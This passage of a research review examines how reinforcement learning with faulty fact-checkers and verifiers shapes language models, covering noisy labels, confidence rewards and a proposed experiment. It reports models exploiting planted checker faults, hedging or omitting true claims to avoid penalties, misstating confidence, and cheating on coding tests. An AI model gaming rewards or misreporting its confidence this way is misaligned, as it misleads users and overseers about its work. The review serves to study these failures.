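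On all of these problems, training gave full reward for the kind of mistake the model itself makes and none for a correct solution. Accuracy on new problems was lower than after training on correct labels, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, three collections of competition-style problems. The drop in accuracy averaged 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were.

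The average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong labels than with the right ones. Zhu and Kang describe a "confirmation bias loop", in which the model collects easy rewards for answers it already favors and stops exploring others. Its output lost variety faster than with correct labels. The model trained on wrong labels also solved fewer problems than the untrained model when both had several attempts at each.

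This is weaker evidence of switching than it may seem. The labels came from problems the model had got wrong, so the reward mostly strengthened existing errors rather than replacing known truths. The reward should also be high from the start if the answer key consists of the model's own answers. Training on wrong answers to 12,769 separate problems evidently didn't teach the model to be wrong in general. With one attempt at each new problem, it did somewhat better than before training and about as well as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format.

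Zhu and Kang then trained on an equal mix of right and wrong labels with five modified algorithms, including a second correction from Cai and colleagues, for which they supplied the true error rates. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on correct labels.

They found similar losses from human errors. Of 600 sampled tasks in which a model translates a question into a database query, 372 had faulty labels. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original labels than on corrected ones. Larger models therefore also lose accuracy, at least on this kind of task.

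### Planted errors and the ways around them

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tests systematic errors one at a time. The researchers trained models to add and subtract long decimals, a task in which software can check every answer exactly, and built specific faults into the checker. Each training step used new problems, so a model could benefit from a fault only by learning its pattern.

| Planted fault | What the models learned | Accuracy |
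|---|---|---|
| Rejects right answers in a common format | To avoid the format | Delayed, then close to normal |
| Rejects right answers in English | Qwen to answer in Chinese, OLMo to add repetitive words that fooled the language detector | Delayed for longer |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | To give approximate answers | Stalled |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | To open with the word and mostly reason correctly | Stalled |
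| Accepts anything containing "python" | To write imitation code with an arbitrary number as its output | Collapsed |

In the survey by Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy is 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" fault and 0.6% with the "python" fault. The word mattered because of the behavior that came with it. Triggers that were common at the start caused collapse if they tended to accompany worse answers, and led to stalling if they tended to accompany better ones. Rare triggers that accompanied worse answers faded.

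The checker's overall error rate was a poor guide to how accurate OLMo would become. The researchers halved the range of approximate answers that the checker accepted, so that the only wrong answers it credited were on one side of the right answer. The checker made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but OLMo ended up less accurate, apparently because the reward pushed it steadily toward overestimates or underestimates.

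The false rejections did little lasting harm because each time the checker rejected only the form of a right answer, and the model could give the same answer in another form. Changing the form usually doesn't help when the checker's source contradicts a true fact. If the correct year is 1553 but the source gives 1554, the checker will still reject 1553 when it is written in Chinese or in Roman numerals.

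A rare false answer is also less likely to fade when the checker contradicts the true one, because the true answer then earns no reward and can't replace the false one. In the arithmetic experiments, the faults that accepted false answers still gave the right answer full reward, so it could replace a rare false one. None of the planted faults both rejected a right answer and accepted a particular wrong one in its place.

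Using a correct checker at every tenth step let the models with stalled accuracy continue to improve. Preventing collapse took a correct checker at every second step, and in most cases the models kept using the trigger anyway. The equivalent for factual claims would be to recheck some training answers with a different search, which could reveal a bad page only if the new search found a better one.

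### Why some researchers find noise harmless

Gupta and Joshi attribute most of the disagreement to the type of error. Plesner and colleagues reversed verdicts at random, while Zhu and Kang rewarded wrong answers that followed the model's own mistakes. Errors that a model can learn to trigger, such as the "python" fault, are a third type. Random errors mostly slow learning, triggered errors can stall or destroy it, and errors tied to particular questions gradually reduce accuracy.

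Random errors can also do harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a Llama model that collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4. The type of random error matters even when $J$ is the same. In the Python experiments by Rad and colleagues, training with a verifier at $J = 0.3$ led to a final score of 16.0 when its errors were mostly false rejections and 14.6 when they were mostly false acceptances. Training with a correct verifier led to a score of 20.8.

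A mistaken contradiction is an error tied to a particular question. A model can exploit it on that question, for example by answering 1554 to match the bad page about Mary I. Gupta and Joshi describe such errors as ones the model can't exploit, which is reasonable if the concern is accuracy on new problems but misleading for the question itself. If 5% of facts are reversed in this way, overall accuracy can fall by at most 5 points, and improvement elsewhere may hide the loss completely.

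### From mathematics to recalled facts

Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use Qwen models, and most of the tasks are mathematical. The algebra of $J$ also applies to factual questions, because it depends only on which answers the model gives and which ones the verifier accepts. Corrections that assume the same error rates for every question fail on factual questions too.

The size of the losses in mathematics probably doesn't carry over to factual recall. A mathematics problem exercises skills that the model uses on other problems, so rewarding a bad solution can weaken those skills. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, for example, wrong labels led to shorter reasoning. Recalling one date exercises much less of what the model needs to recall others. Yue and Vance found that models rewarded for arbitrary factual errors memorized them one question at a time, with almost no effect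 on new questions.

This protects other facts only if the errors are unrelated. Suppose the verifier's pages date English events by the old calendar, in which the year began on 25 March. They would put the death of Elizabeth I, on 24 March 1603, in 1602, and would be a year early for every other English event that fell between 1 January and 24 March before 1752. A model could learn that rule and apply it to events absent from its training. This would be the learnable kind of mistake in the theorem by Friedl and colleagues, and a model that had already learned the modern dates would give the verifier's dates instead.

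One could test this directly in the setup of *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to short factual questions, without documents or written reasoning, and grades each answer only as right or wrong. Replacing some of the correct reference answers with wrong ones that the model already gives occasionally would show how often training makes it switch to them.

### Whether the model comes to believe the rival

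If a trained model answers 1554, forced answering can't show whether it still stores the correct date, because there is no refusal to block. Related questions are more informative. Mary was 37 when she became queen and reigned for five years. If the model still gives both figures correctly, training has at least not changed the rest of its knowledge to fit the new date. This doesn't prove that the model still represents 1553 as the true date, since models can store inconsistent facts. Internal activations can also provide evidence. Using a probe, Bottman and Oblomkov could still tell true from false after their models had learned to bluff.

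A model might also start to write claims without regard to whether they are true, without acquiring a new belief. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on human preferences shifts models toward indifference to truth. The rewards in that work reflect what people like, so it shows that rewards can have this effect but doesn't show that a fact checker's errors do.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) come closer to testing what a model believes after it is rewarded for falsehood. They first trained Qwen3-8B on invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat thousands of false facts as true. Each document came after a prompt that stated its false fact. They then trained the model with GRPO, giving it a reward of 1 if it acted as though a false fact in its prompt were true and never mentioned the prompt as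 its source.

The tests used false facts from outside the training data. They included estimates that depend on the fact only indirectly, debugging tasks whose solution depends on it, and conversations in which the user challenges the answer. Even before GRPO, the model reasoned from most kinds of false fact nearly as often as models trained on thousands of documents about that one fact. GRPO made it cite the prompt less and hold its position more often when challenged, though still less often than those models did. It did slightly worse after GRPO on questions that assumed the true fact.

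Sutradhar and Roger also translated the model's activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms were common when the original model processed a false fact in its prompt. In the trained model, both before and after GRPO, they were about as rare as for true facts. That looks more like the model believing the false fact than knowingly going along with it. But Sutradhar and Roger warn that their main behavioral measure of belief is harder to trust because the GRPO reward closely resembled it.

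The experiment probably makes belief easier to produce than factuality training does, because the false fact is in the prompt when the model answers and the earlier training supplied hundreds of documents for each fact it used. A reward for answering 1554 comes with no supporting details about Mary's age, her predecessor or the length of her reign, so it may change the answer to one question without changing the model's related knowledge.

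## Hedging and stated confidence under an unreliable verifier

A model that loses reward for correctly answering 1553 can state the date less firmly, or write a biography of Mary I that leaves it out, instead of switching to 1554 or saying "I don't know". Whether either change increases its reward depends on how the software handles hedged sentences when it extracts claims for checking.

### One true sentence, five ways

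| Form | What the model writes | If a page gives 1554 | If no page gives the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | Mary became queen in July 1553. | Contradicted | Unverifiable |
| Vague wording | Mary became queen in the 1550s. | Supported | Sometimes supported |
| Verbal doubt | I think Mary became queen in July 1553, but I'm not sure. | Depends on the extractor | Depends on the extractor |
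| Numerical confidence | Mary became queen in July 1553. (Confidence: 6 out of 10) | Contradicted | Unverifiable |
| Omission | Nothing about the date | No verdict | No verdict |

Vague wording is the safest way to keep some of the content, because the bad page supports "the 1550s" as well as a good one would. Even a page that doesn't date her accession may support "the 1550s", for example by dating one of her laws to 1555. A page that gives either 1553 or 1554 also supports "in 1553 or 1554".

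The effect of verbal doubt is harder to predict. If the extractor drops "I think", the verifier checks the plain claim and the hedge doesn't help the score. If the extractor keeps the phrase, the claim is about the model's opinion, which no web page can confirm. The extractor might also discard the sentence, since VeriScore is meant to skip opinions. Binary RAR has no extraction step, so its judge has to decide whether "I think it was 1553" conflicts with a page that gives 1554.

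Adding a confidence number after a claim doesn't change the claim, so it helps only if the reward takes the number into account. Leaving the claim out always prevents the fact checker from contradicting it, and can also raise a precision score.

Some systems screen out vague claims. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) uses a prompt that rejects claims with ambiguous references or subjective terms. In the prompt's examples, a claim that cheaper gold could be more viable in consumer electronics passes, and a claim that some obese people can be healthy fails. "Mary became queen in the 1550s" would presumably pass, because it is specific enough to check. This kind of screen therefore removes empty statements but doesn't stop a model from replacing an exact year with a decade.

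The worked examples that start a model's training may also teach it to be vague. Liu and Wang's prompt repeats the Haymarket example from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues and adds confidence scores. The claim that police killed exactly two demonstrators gets 0.4, the claim that they killed several gets 0.95, and the answer uses the second claim. In another example, about the French cave of Pech Merle, the answer omits the discoverers' names because the model is unsure of them.

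### What a confidence reward teaches

A confidence reward pays the model for stating a number that fits the verdict. Suppose the model states a confidence $c$ and the verifier accepts the claim with probability $q$. A logarithmic score gives $\log c$ if the verifier accepts the claim and $\log(1-c)$ if it doesn't, so the expected score is

$$q\log c + (1-q)\log(1-c)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives

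$$\frac{q}{c} - \frac{1-q}{1-c} = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad c = q$$

This is a maximum, because the second derivative is negative everywhere. The best report is therefore $q$, the chance that the verifier accepts the claim. The chance $p$ that the claim is true affects the best report only through $q = p\,s_T + (1-p)\,s_F$, as before. A squared-error score has the same optimum. With an absolute-error score, the best report is 1 if $q$ is above one half and 0 if it is below.

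Suppose the verifier supports 30% of true claims of a certain kind, can't settle 60% and contradicts 10%, and the model is certain that its claims of this kind are true. If unverifiable claims count as wrong, the best stated confidence is 30%. If the score leaves them out, only the other 40% count, and the best stated confidence is 0.30/0.40, or 75%. The next table adds two other ways of treating unverifiable claims. It also shows the best stated confidence for claims the model knows to be false, using the invented rates from earlier (10% supported, 50% unverifiable, 40% contradicted).

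| Treatment of unverifiable claims | Best report, true claim | Best report, false claim | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Half right | 60% | 35% | 25 points |
| Left out of the score | 75% | 20% | 55 points |
| Right | 90% | 60% | 30 points |

No treatment of unverifiable claims gets a model that is certain of a claim to report 100% confidence. Excluding them from scoring separates true claims from false ones best at these rates, but it has a drawback if the model also chooses what to write. A logarithmic score is never above zero, so an unscored claim does at least as well as any scored one. A true claim with a 30% chance of acceptance scores −0.61 on average, even with the best possible report. The model can do better by writing a claim that the checker can't verify, or one whose verdict is certain, including an obvious falsehood stated with 0% confidence.

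These percentages are averages over a kind of claim. If the same bad page contradicts the same true date on every pass through the training data, the confidence that earns the most reward for that date is 0%. On new questions, the model can only apply rates for kinds of claim that it recognizes. For example, a confidence reward based on Yue and Vance's strict Qwen3.5 judge would teach Llama to report about 13% for correct capitals of former states and 86% for correct capitals of present-day ones, because those are the shares the judge accepted. Users would still see the capital of Yugoslavia, but with a stated confidence of about 13%.

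### How well models learn to state a number

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LOVEC*, use a reward close to this one. Their method, LoVeC, trains a model to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a long answer. A verifier reads retrieved pages and rates each sentence from 0 to 10. With the rating and the confidence both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as $f$ and $c$, the reward for $n$ sentences is

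$$\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 + \frac{f_i \log c_i + (1-f_i)\log(1-c_i)}{R_{\max}}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ and $R_{\max}$ only set the scale. The best confidence is the average rating that the verifier would give. A hallucinated sentence costs almost nothing if the model marks it as doubtful.

Their code also stretches the score and adds a small bonus for sentences with high ratings. Stretching lowers the best report in the 30% example to about 28%, which still rounds to 3 out of 10. With both changes, a sentence that the verifier always rates 10 can earn about 33 points, while a true sentence that it rates 10 only 30% of the time, and 0 otherwise, can earn about 28. The model therefore gains a little by replacing hard-to-check details with easy-to-check ones.

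Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained one version with GRPO, using a frozen copy of the model as the verifier, and another with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better. The better response in each pair had GPT-4o's ratings as its confidence scores, and the worse one had different numbers chosen at random. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on WildHallucinations, where each model rated sentences in a fixed text.

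| Method | Mean squared error | Calibration error | Rank correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10.8 | 6.0 | 9.1 |
| LUQ, which compares several sampled answers | 14.5 | 21.5 | 56.8 |
| Supervised training only | 9.1 | 15.2 | 51.1 |
| GRPO, absolute-error reward | 8.5 | 10.8 | 54.3 |
| GRPO, squared-error reward | 7.0 | 8.7 | 55.1 |
| GRPO, logarithmic reward | 5.7 | 2.5 | 57.0 |
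| DPO | 6.0 | 5.0 | 60.4 |

All figures are percentages, and lower is better in the first two columns. The untrained model's calibration error is low because its confidence is about right on average, but its confidence differs little between good and bad sentences.

GPT-4o supplied the ratings for this test, so the table shows how well stated confidence predicts a verifier's ratings. Two annotators rated 312 sentences, and their average ratings correlated at 0.88 with GPT-4o's. But they followed the same instructions as GPT-4o, and they didn't assess the much weaker copy of Llama that supplied the GRPO reward.

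When the models wrote their own answers, GRPO barely changed the average length (from 134 words to 131) or the average rating (from 0.72 to 0.73). That is some evidence against large-scale omission, but neither measure would detect a model that had replaced exact years with decades.

Liu and Wang had much less success with GRPO. They rewarded correct claims and accurate confidence together, using squared error, and about 95% of the model's stated confidences ended up above 0.9 whether or not the claims were correct. GRPO compares whole responses, which differ more in their claims than in how well their stated confidence matches the claims' correctness. Rewarding calibration alone didn't help either. The chance that a correct claim had a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one stayed at about 60%. It rose to 65% only when they used DPO on pairs of responses with the same claims but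 different confidences.

It isn't clear why GRPO worked in one case and failed in the other. The two projects differ in the scoring rule, the unit they score and how much the model reasons before it gives a confidence number. The derivation gives the target of a confidence reward, but a training run can fail to reach it.

### Where each method puts unsettled claims

LoVeC's rating scale has no rating for claims that the evidence neither confirms nor refutes. The instructions reserve a 10 for sentences whose facts are all verifiably accurate, so a strict verifier would mark down a true detail that the pages don't mention. A lenient verifier might give the same detail a 10 from memory. In the example above, the model could learn to report anything from 30% to 90%.

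Liu and Wang give inconclusive claims their own label. Their model reasons about a question, lists separate claims with a confidence for each, and bases its answer on that list. To prepare the first training examples, they check the claims with VeriScore. A larger model then revises the stated confidence to above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. If supported claims are set to 0.9, the average target in the example is 0.57.

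The last stage of their training uses GRPO, and each claim adds $z - 0.6$ to the reward, where $z$ is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one. They don't specify $z$ for inconclusive claims. A true claim from the example lowers the expected reward by 0.3 if inconclusive claims count as incorrect and raises it by 0.3 if they count as correct.

*Only Say What You Know* does not distinguish unsettled claims from contradicted ones. Its method, calibration-aware generation, scores each step of a model's reasoning by the share of the step's claims that VeriScore rates as supported, then labels the step reliable or unreliable. The models are trained with supervised learning, and smaller models are then also trained by distillation from a larger one. Neither stage uses reinforcement learning.

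| Method | Unit | Unsettled claims count as | Result for the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Zhu and colleagues | Sentence | Whatever the verifier decides | Best report between 30% and 90% |
| Liu and Wang, confidence labels | Claim | About 0.5 | Average target of 57% |
| Liu and Wang, final reward | Claim | Not specified | Expected reward changes by −0.3 or +0.3 |
| *Only Say What You Know* | Reasoning step | Unsupported | A step with one such claim is "reliable" 30% of the time |

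A false rejection can also teach a model to invent reasons for doubt. In Liu and Wang's method, a larger model revises the confidence scores in the training answers and must write first-person reasons that fit each label. In the worked example in its instructions, an answer states with 99% confidence that the lithium ions in a lithium-ion battery move from the cathode to the anode during charging and back again during use. This is the standard textbook account, but the example labels both claims incorrect. The revised answer lowers the confidence to 0.1 and 0.05 and explains that the writer finds the two directions easy to confuse.

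### When low confidence removes the claim

A user who sees "30%" beside a true claim can look the claim up, but many systems filter out low-confidence claims before the user sees them. Liu and Wang keep only claims with a stated confidence above 0.8. In the example, reports of 30%, 57% and 75% would all miss that threshold, so the answer would leave out every true claim of this kind. Only counting unverifiable claims as right, which gives a report of 90%, would keep them in the answer.

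Filtering works well by their measure, although that measure also improves when a model drops true claims that VeriScore can't confirm. VeriScore supported 84.4% of the claims in their Llama model's answers to FactBench, a set of questions that tend to produce hallucinations, and 65.9% of those in biographies. With the reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, the figures were 77.1% and 47.1%. On a test with reference lists of facts, the model covered about as many of the facts as the untrained model. But on FactBench, the final model's stated confidence was still a fairly weak guide to whether a claim was correct, ranking a correct claim above an incorrect one 67% of the time.

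Calibration-aware generation builds the filter into the training data by having GPT-5 rewrite each answer to drop or soften anything that came from unreliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this raised the share of claims that were supported from 67.8% to 79.8%. The full method raised the average VeriScore across five test sets from 61.5 to 71.8 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 65.6 to 70.6 for Qwen3-8B. Binary RAR reached 68.1 and 65.8 in the same comparison.

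The answers also became 56–63% shorter across three Qwen models, while the reasoning before them shrank by only 3–13%. The reasoning evidently still covered much of what the answers left out. *Only Say What You Know* also reports that randomly changing "unreliable" labels to "reliable" made answers longer, and the reverse change made them shorter. A verifier that wrongly marks true steps as unreliable would therefore train the model to omit them.

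The paper justifies its cutoff with a short proof. As with abstention, a step is worth including if its chance of being true is at least a threshold, $u_2/(u_1+u_2)$, where $u_1$ is the gain from a true step and $u_2$ the loss from a false one. If the verifier's score is always within $\epsilon$ of that chance, using the score instead loses at most $(u_1+u_2)\epsilon$ per step. For a step with a single true claim that the search can't confirm, the score is 0 when it should be close to 1, so $\epsilon$ is also close to 1 and the bound is too loose to guarantee anything.

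### Hedging to get past a judge

The most direct report of models hedging to avoid a penalty concerns image captions. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a model to write long captions and has a judge compare each one with a reference caption, then check the differences against the image. It describes hedging as a common way for models to exploit such rewards but doesn't report how often it happens.

It has two defenses. The judge's instructions count "A or B" or "possibly A" as an error when the image clearly settles the matter, and allow such wording when the image is ambiguous. Software also counts phrases such as "perhaps", "roughly" and "hard to tell", and multiplies the reward $R$ by a penalty:

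$$R \leftarrow R\cdot e^{-0.1\,\max(0,\;n_{\text{amb}} - n_{\text{free}})}$$

Here $n_{\text{amb}}$ is the number of hedging phrases and $n_{\text{free}}$ is the number allowed, one for every 90 words. A 200-word caption with seven hedges has five too many and keeps 61% of its reward.

A fact checker with this rule would treat truths it cannot confirm very differently from truths it contradicts. If no page gives the year of Mary's accession, the evidence is ambiguous and the model may hedge. If a bad page gives 1554, the judge would treat the evidence as clear and penalize "1553 or 1554" as well as the correct 1553. The model would then be left to omit the date, abstain or give the false one. Counting hedging phrases would also penalize sincere doubt but miss vague wording such as "one of the busiest", which contains none.

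Models seem to omit more when a reward penalizes errors heavily. *ClaimDiff-RL* includes two simpler rewards in which a judge scores the whole caption from 0 to 10. In both, the judge is instructed to penalize hedging when the image is clear, and both led to shorter captions with fewer hallucinations and more missing facts. In a separate test of the main method, heavier penalties for serious errors reduced hallucinations from 2.18 to 1.32 per caption and raised missing facts from 0.49 to 0.92. The incentive to hedge or omit may be stronger in fact checking, where evidence is often missing, than in captioning, where every visual claim can be checked against the image.

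### Is it honest to hedge a disputed truth?

One view is that a model should express less confidence in a claim that a fact checker contradicts. Readers want to know when sources disagree, and a contradiction is evidence that the claim is wrong. Language models are also often overconfident. If a verifier rejects many of a model's claims about minor historical figures because they are wrong, learning to state lower confidence in such claims makes the model's stated confidence better match its accuracy.

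The opposing view is that the model misreports its belief. LoVeC's instructions define the number as how certain the model is that the sentence is factually correct, but the reward depends on how well the number predicts the verifier's rating. The two can differ widely when the verifier is poor. Suppose a model is 95% sure of a claim of the kind in the example. If unverifiable claims count as wrong, the report that maximizes expected reward is 29%. By Bayes' rule, someone who started out equally sure should still be 83% sure after seeing the verifier contradict the claim. After seeing it fail to settle the claim, they should be 96% sure, because at these rates true claims are slightly more likely than false ones to be unverifiable. Reporting 29% would therefore be dishonest after either verdict, though "probably" would be an honest hedge after a contradiction.

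The second view is more convincing for facts that the model recalls reliably. For these facts, the lower number reflects gaps in the search or errors on the page, so it misleads the user about the model's own certainty. It would be accurate if the system presented it as the chance that an automatic search will confirm the claim. The first view is stronger for facts that the model recalls only some of the time, because part of the drop in confidence is justified.

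Vague wording and omission don't misstate what the model believes. A model that says Mary became queen in the 1550s does believe it, but a reader may wrongly infer that the model doesn't know the year. Omitting the date may give the same impression.

The most informative hedge would keep the date and report the dispute: "Mary became queen in July 1553, though one page gives 1554." A model can say this honestly only if it has seen the page, and in most factuality training it hasn't. The reward wouldn't favor the sentence anyway, because the 1553 claim would be extracted and the verifier would contradict it.

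## An experiment that would separate the two cases

A direct test would take facts a model knows, have the verifier contradict some of them and find nothing about others, and compare what the model learns to say. A non-exhaustive literature search found no study that does this. Yue and Vance come closest with their twelve hand-set verdicts, but their graders read no documents and could only accept or reject.

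Most parts of the design proposed below come from published experiments, but nobody has combined them, and the predicted results are calculations.

### Four versions of one page

The experimenters would collect 100 questions that the model can answer without documents, find a page of evidence for each, and edit every page into four versions. For Mary I's accession, the versions could be these:

| Version of the page | Year it gives | Verdict on 1553 | Verdict on 1554 |
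|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 1553 | Supported | Contradicted |
| Contradicting, rival supported | 1554 | Contradicted | Supported |
| Contradicting, rival not supported | 1571 | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Silent | None | Unverifiable | Unverifiable |

Before training, the model sometimes answers 1554 but never 1571, so the third version contradicts the true answer without rewarding any false answer the model gives. It doesn't support "the 1550s" either, because 1571 is in another decade. A silent page can't support 1554, because any page that does also contradicts 1553.

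Each of the four training runs would start from the same untrained model and use each version for 25 of the 100 questions. The experimenters would assign the versions at random in the first run, then move each question to the next version in each later run. Every question would be used in all four versions, so the experimenters could compare the results for the same fact across versions.

The other 650 training questions would have accurate pages. The verifier would then reject 75 known answers, or 10% of the training set. Rejecting a much larger share could make the model abstain on every question, as happened with the NQ-open answer key. Questions with overlapping content should share a version, because near-duplicates with different versions would make the comparison less clear. In Yue and Vance's PopQA data, 324 of the 750 test questions nearly duplicated a training question.

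### Four rewards

The experimenters would repeat these runs with a support-required reward and a contradiction-only reward, each with and without a reward for abstaining. The support-required and contradiction-only rewards should use the same scoring formula and differ only in whether unverifiable claims get credit. Comparing VeriScore with Binary RAR would not isolate the effect of that credit because they differ in too many other ways.

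The earlier formula for the optimum under a drift penalty gives a prediction for each combination. As before, β is 0.2, and the model starts by giving the true answer 90% of the time, the rival 4%, a vague answer 3% and "I don't know" 3%. Each cell shows the predicted percentages for the true answer, the rival and "I don't know", in that order, and vague answers make up the rest.

| Page | Support-required, abstaining earns 0.5 | Support-required, abstaining earns 0 | Contradiction-only, abstaining earns 1 | Contradiction-only, abstaining earns 0 |
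|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 94 / 0 / 3 | 97 / 0 / 0 |
| Contradicting, rival supported | 12 / 82 / 5 | 13 / 86 / 0 | 6 / 38 / 28 | 8 / 52 / 0 |
| Contradicting, rival not supported | 67 / 3 / 27 | 90 / 4 / 3 | 17 / 1 / 82 | 90 / 4 / 3 |
| Silent | 67 / 3 / 27 | 90 / 4 / 3 | 90 / 4 / 3 | 93 / 4 / 0 |

Under a support-required reward, the last two rows are identical because contradicted and unverifiable answers both earn 0. Any difference between contradiction and silence must then come from the reward for the rival. This also gives a check on the experiment, because if the model responds differently to the last two versions, the rewards probably differ in some unintended way, perhaps because the verifier treats vague answers differently.

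Under a contradiction-only reward, a contradiction makes the true answer less likely even without a rival answer, as long as abstaining earns some reward. At the optimum, the true answer's probability falls to 17% if the page contradicts it and stays at 90% if the page doesn't address it. Real training runs stop well short of the optimum, so the order of these figures is a better guide than their size.

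The support-required runs reject the same number of facts under each of the three faulty versions. The contradiction-only runs give silent facts full credit, so they reject 50 known answers instead of 75. The experimenters could equalize the totals by giving contradicting pages to 25 of the other questions in those runs. The number of rejected replies will still diverge during training, because a model that starts to abstain gives fewer answers to reject. This divergence is a result of the treatment, so the analysis shouldn't correct for it.

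The reward for abstaining needs a trial run with supporting pages only, because the four versions will all look the same if a model abstains on everything. In the mathematics experiments by Bottman and Oblomkov, the model abstained on 1–3% of new problems when the penalty for errors was a quarter or four-fifths of the level at which answering and abstaining would break even. When the penalty was far above that level, the model abstained on nearly all of them.

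Mixing the versions within each category of question keeps the model from learning a rule about that category. To test for such rules, the experimenters would need separate runs in which every question in a category has the same version. For example, they could delete the capital from every training page about a former state, or replace it with a rival city, and then ask the model about other former states. Under a support-required reward that also gives credit for abstaining, deletion should teach the model to abstain across the category. Replacement can teach a false answer for new states only if the replacement cities follow a pattern, such as always being the state's largest city.

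### Choosing the facts and checking the verdicts

Half of the facts should be ones that the model gets right in at least 31 of 32 samples, which is close to Yue and Vance's definition of "sure". Even at 31 of 32, a group of eight answers includes a different answer only about 22% of the time, so the model's answers on these facts should change little. The other half should be facts that the model gets right in at least 22 of the 32 samples while giving the same false answer in two to seven. On these, the model could realistically switch to the false answer.

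Finding enough facts shouldn't be hard. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) screened 4,000 questions and found 1,252 that a 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly without a document. It used the same 1,252 questions for every training method to compare results question by question with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions whose outcome differs between two conditions. If six facts switched with one version and none with the other, the p-value would be 0.03.

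However, facts in the same run aren't independent because they share one set of weights, so the experimenters should also compare whole runs. This requires repeating the rotation with new random assignments. Five repeats with four rewards would take 80 runs. Yue and Vance's runs took about three hours each on one GPU, so 80 would take about 240 hours, plus the time to read documents.

The verifier also has to return the intended verdicts. The prompt by Saeed and Razniewski suits this design because it never treats missing evidence as a refutation. The rule used by Ai and colleagues would return "refute" after a thorough search that found nothing, which would merge two of the conditions. Even with the right prompt, the verifier might rely on a date for Mary becoming queen that it learned in training. The experimenters should therefore test the verifier on the true answer, the rival and a vague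 answer with all four pages before assigning any versions. They would drop a fact from every condition if any verdict was wrong.

### Implanting facts that the verifier lacks

Facts from pretraining are real knowledge, but the verifier has probably learned them too, and experimenters don't control how firmly the model holds them. They could instead implant new facts by synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on thousands of invented documents that present a statement as true.

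In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used 40,000 such documents per fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One implanted false claim was that cakes should be baked at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They tested whether the model used this figure when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, and whether it defended the figure in a debate. Models usually passed such tests when the implanted claim was plausible, but their belief in absurd claims was fragile. For example, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticize a text.

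Implanting beliefs also allows a cleaner comparison, because the page used to check the claim doesn't need to be edited. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what a grader rewards. The same method could teach one copy that an obscure bridge opened in 1931 and another that it opened in 1934. A page giving 1931 would support the first copy's belief and contradict the second's. If the bridge is invented, neither date is true, so the test concerns the model's beliefs rather than the truth. If the bridge is real and one copy is taught its actual opening date, that copy's belief would be true. The date should be well documented but unknown to both the original model and the verifier.

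Obscure facts with no recent date would work better than recent events, because models can decline to answer questions about events after their training data ended. When Slocum and colleagues asked such questions, the fine-tuned models declined 20% of the time and the original model 50%, citing the cutoff. These refusals would be hard to distinguish from abstention caused by the reward.

Sutradhar and Roger found that training on documents about a single fact can also harm a model's ability to tell real things from invented ones. A model they trained on documents about thousands of facts, with each fact stated in the prompt, kept most of this ability. In the proposed design, the prompt couldn't state the fact, because the model has to recall it. The supporting pages would be a control, because any damage from implanting should appear there too.

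### Are implanted beliefs real enough?

Two studies from 2026 give reasons for doubt. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested whether an implanted belief still shapes a model during later reinforcement learning. Models that learn to cheat on coding tests often become deceptive or harmful in other settings, but telling a model in its prompt that such cheating is acceptable can prevent this. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection from about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a helpful way to expose flaws in tests.

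Llama-3.3-70B appeared to accept the idea. It described cheating favorably, applied the idea in related contexts and defended it when challenged. Jose and Stastny then trained it on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, which it learned to pass by cheating. The implanted belief did not protect against misalignment. Models with it scored worse, at 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. Stating the idea in the prompt did protect against misalignment.

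A second set of documents linked cheating to consequentialist ethics, a connection the model didn't already make. After the same kind of reinforcement learning, the model trained on these documents gave consequentialist reasons for its moral judgments much more often. The documents alone had little effect, as did the cheating alone. Jose and Stastny conclude that, at this scale, synthetic documents can create a new association that survives later training but can't override an old one.

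This is a reason for the proposed experiment to use facts about things the model has never heard of rather than replacements for facts it already knows. But Jose and Stastny used one model and one training environment, and they studied a broad attitude rather than a date. They also didn't test whether an implanted fact survives a reward that penalizes it. If models abandon implanted facts more easily than facts from pretraining, an experiment using only implanted facts would exaggerate the danger of switching, so the design needs both kinds.

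The second study, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), concerns how to tell what a trained model believes. It examined seven families of models that researchers had trained to hide something and then used to test lie detectors. It found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. A model may instead have learned only to produce certain replies. For example, one earlier model was supposed to believe that its user was female while denying any knowledge of the user's gender, but in new situations it assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

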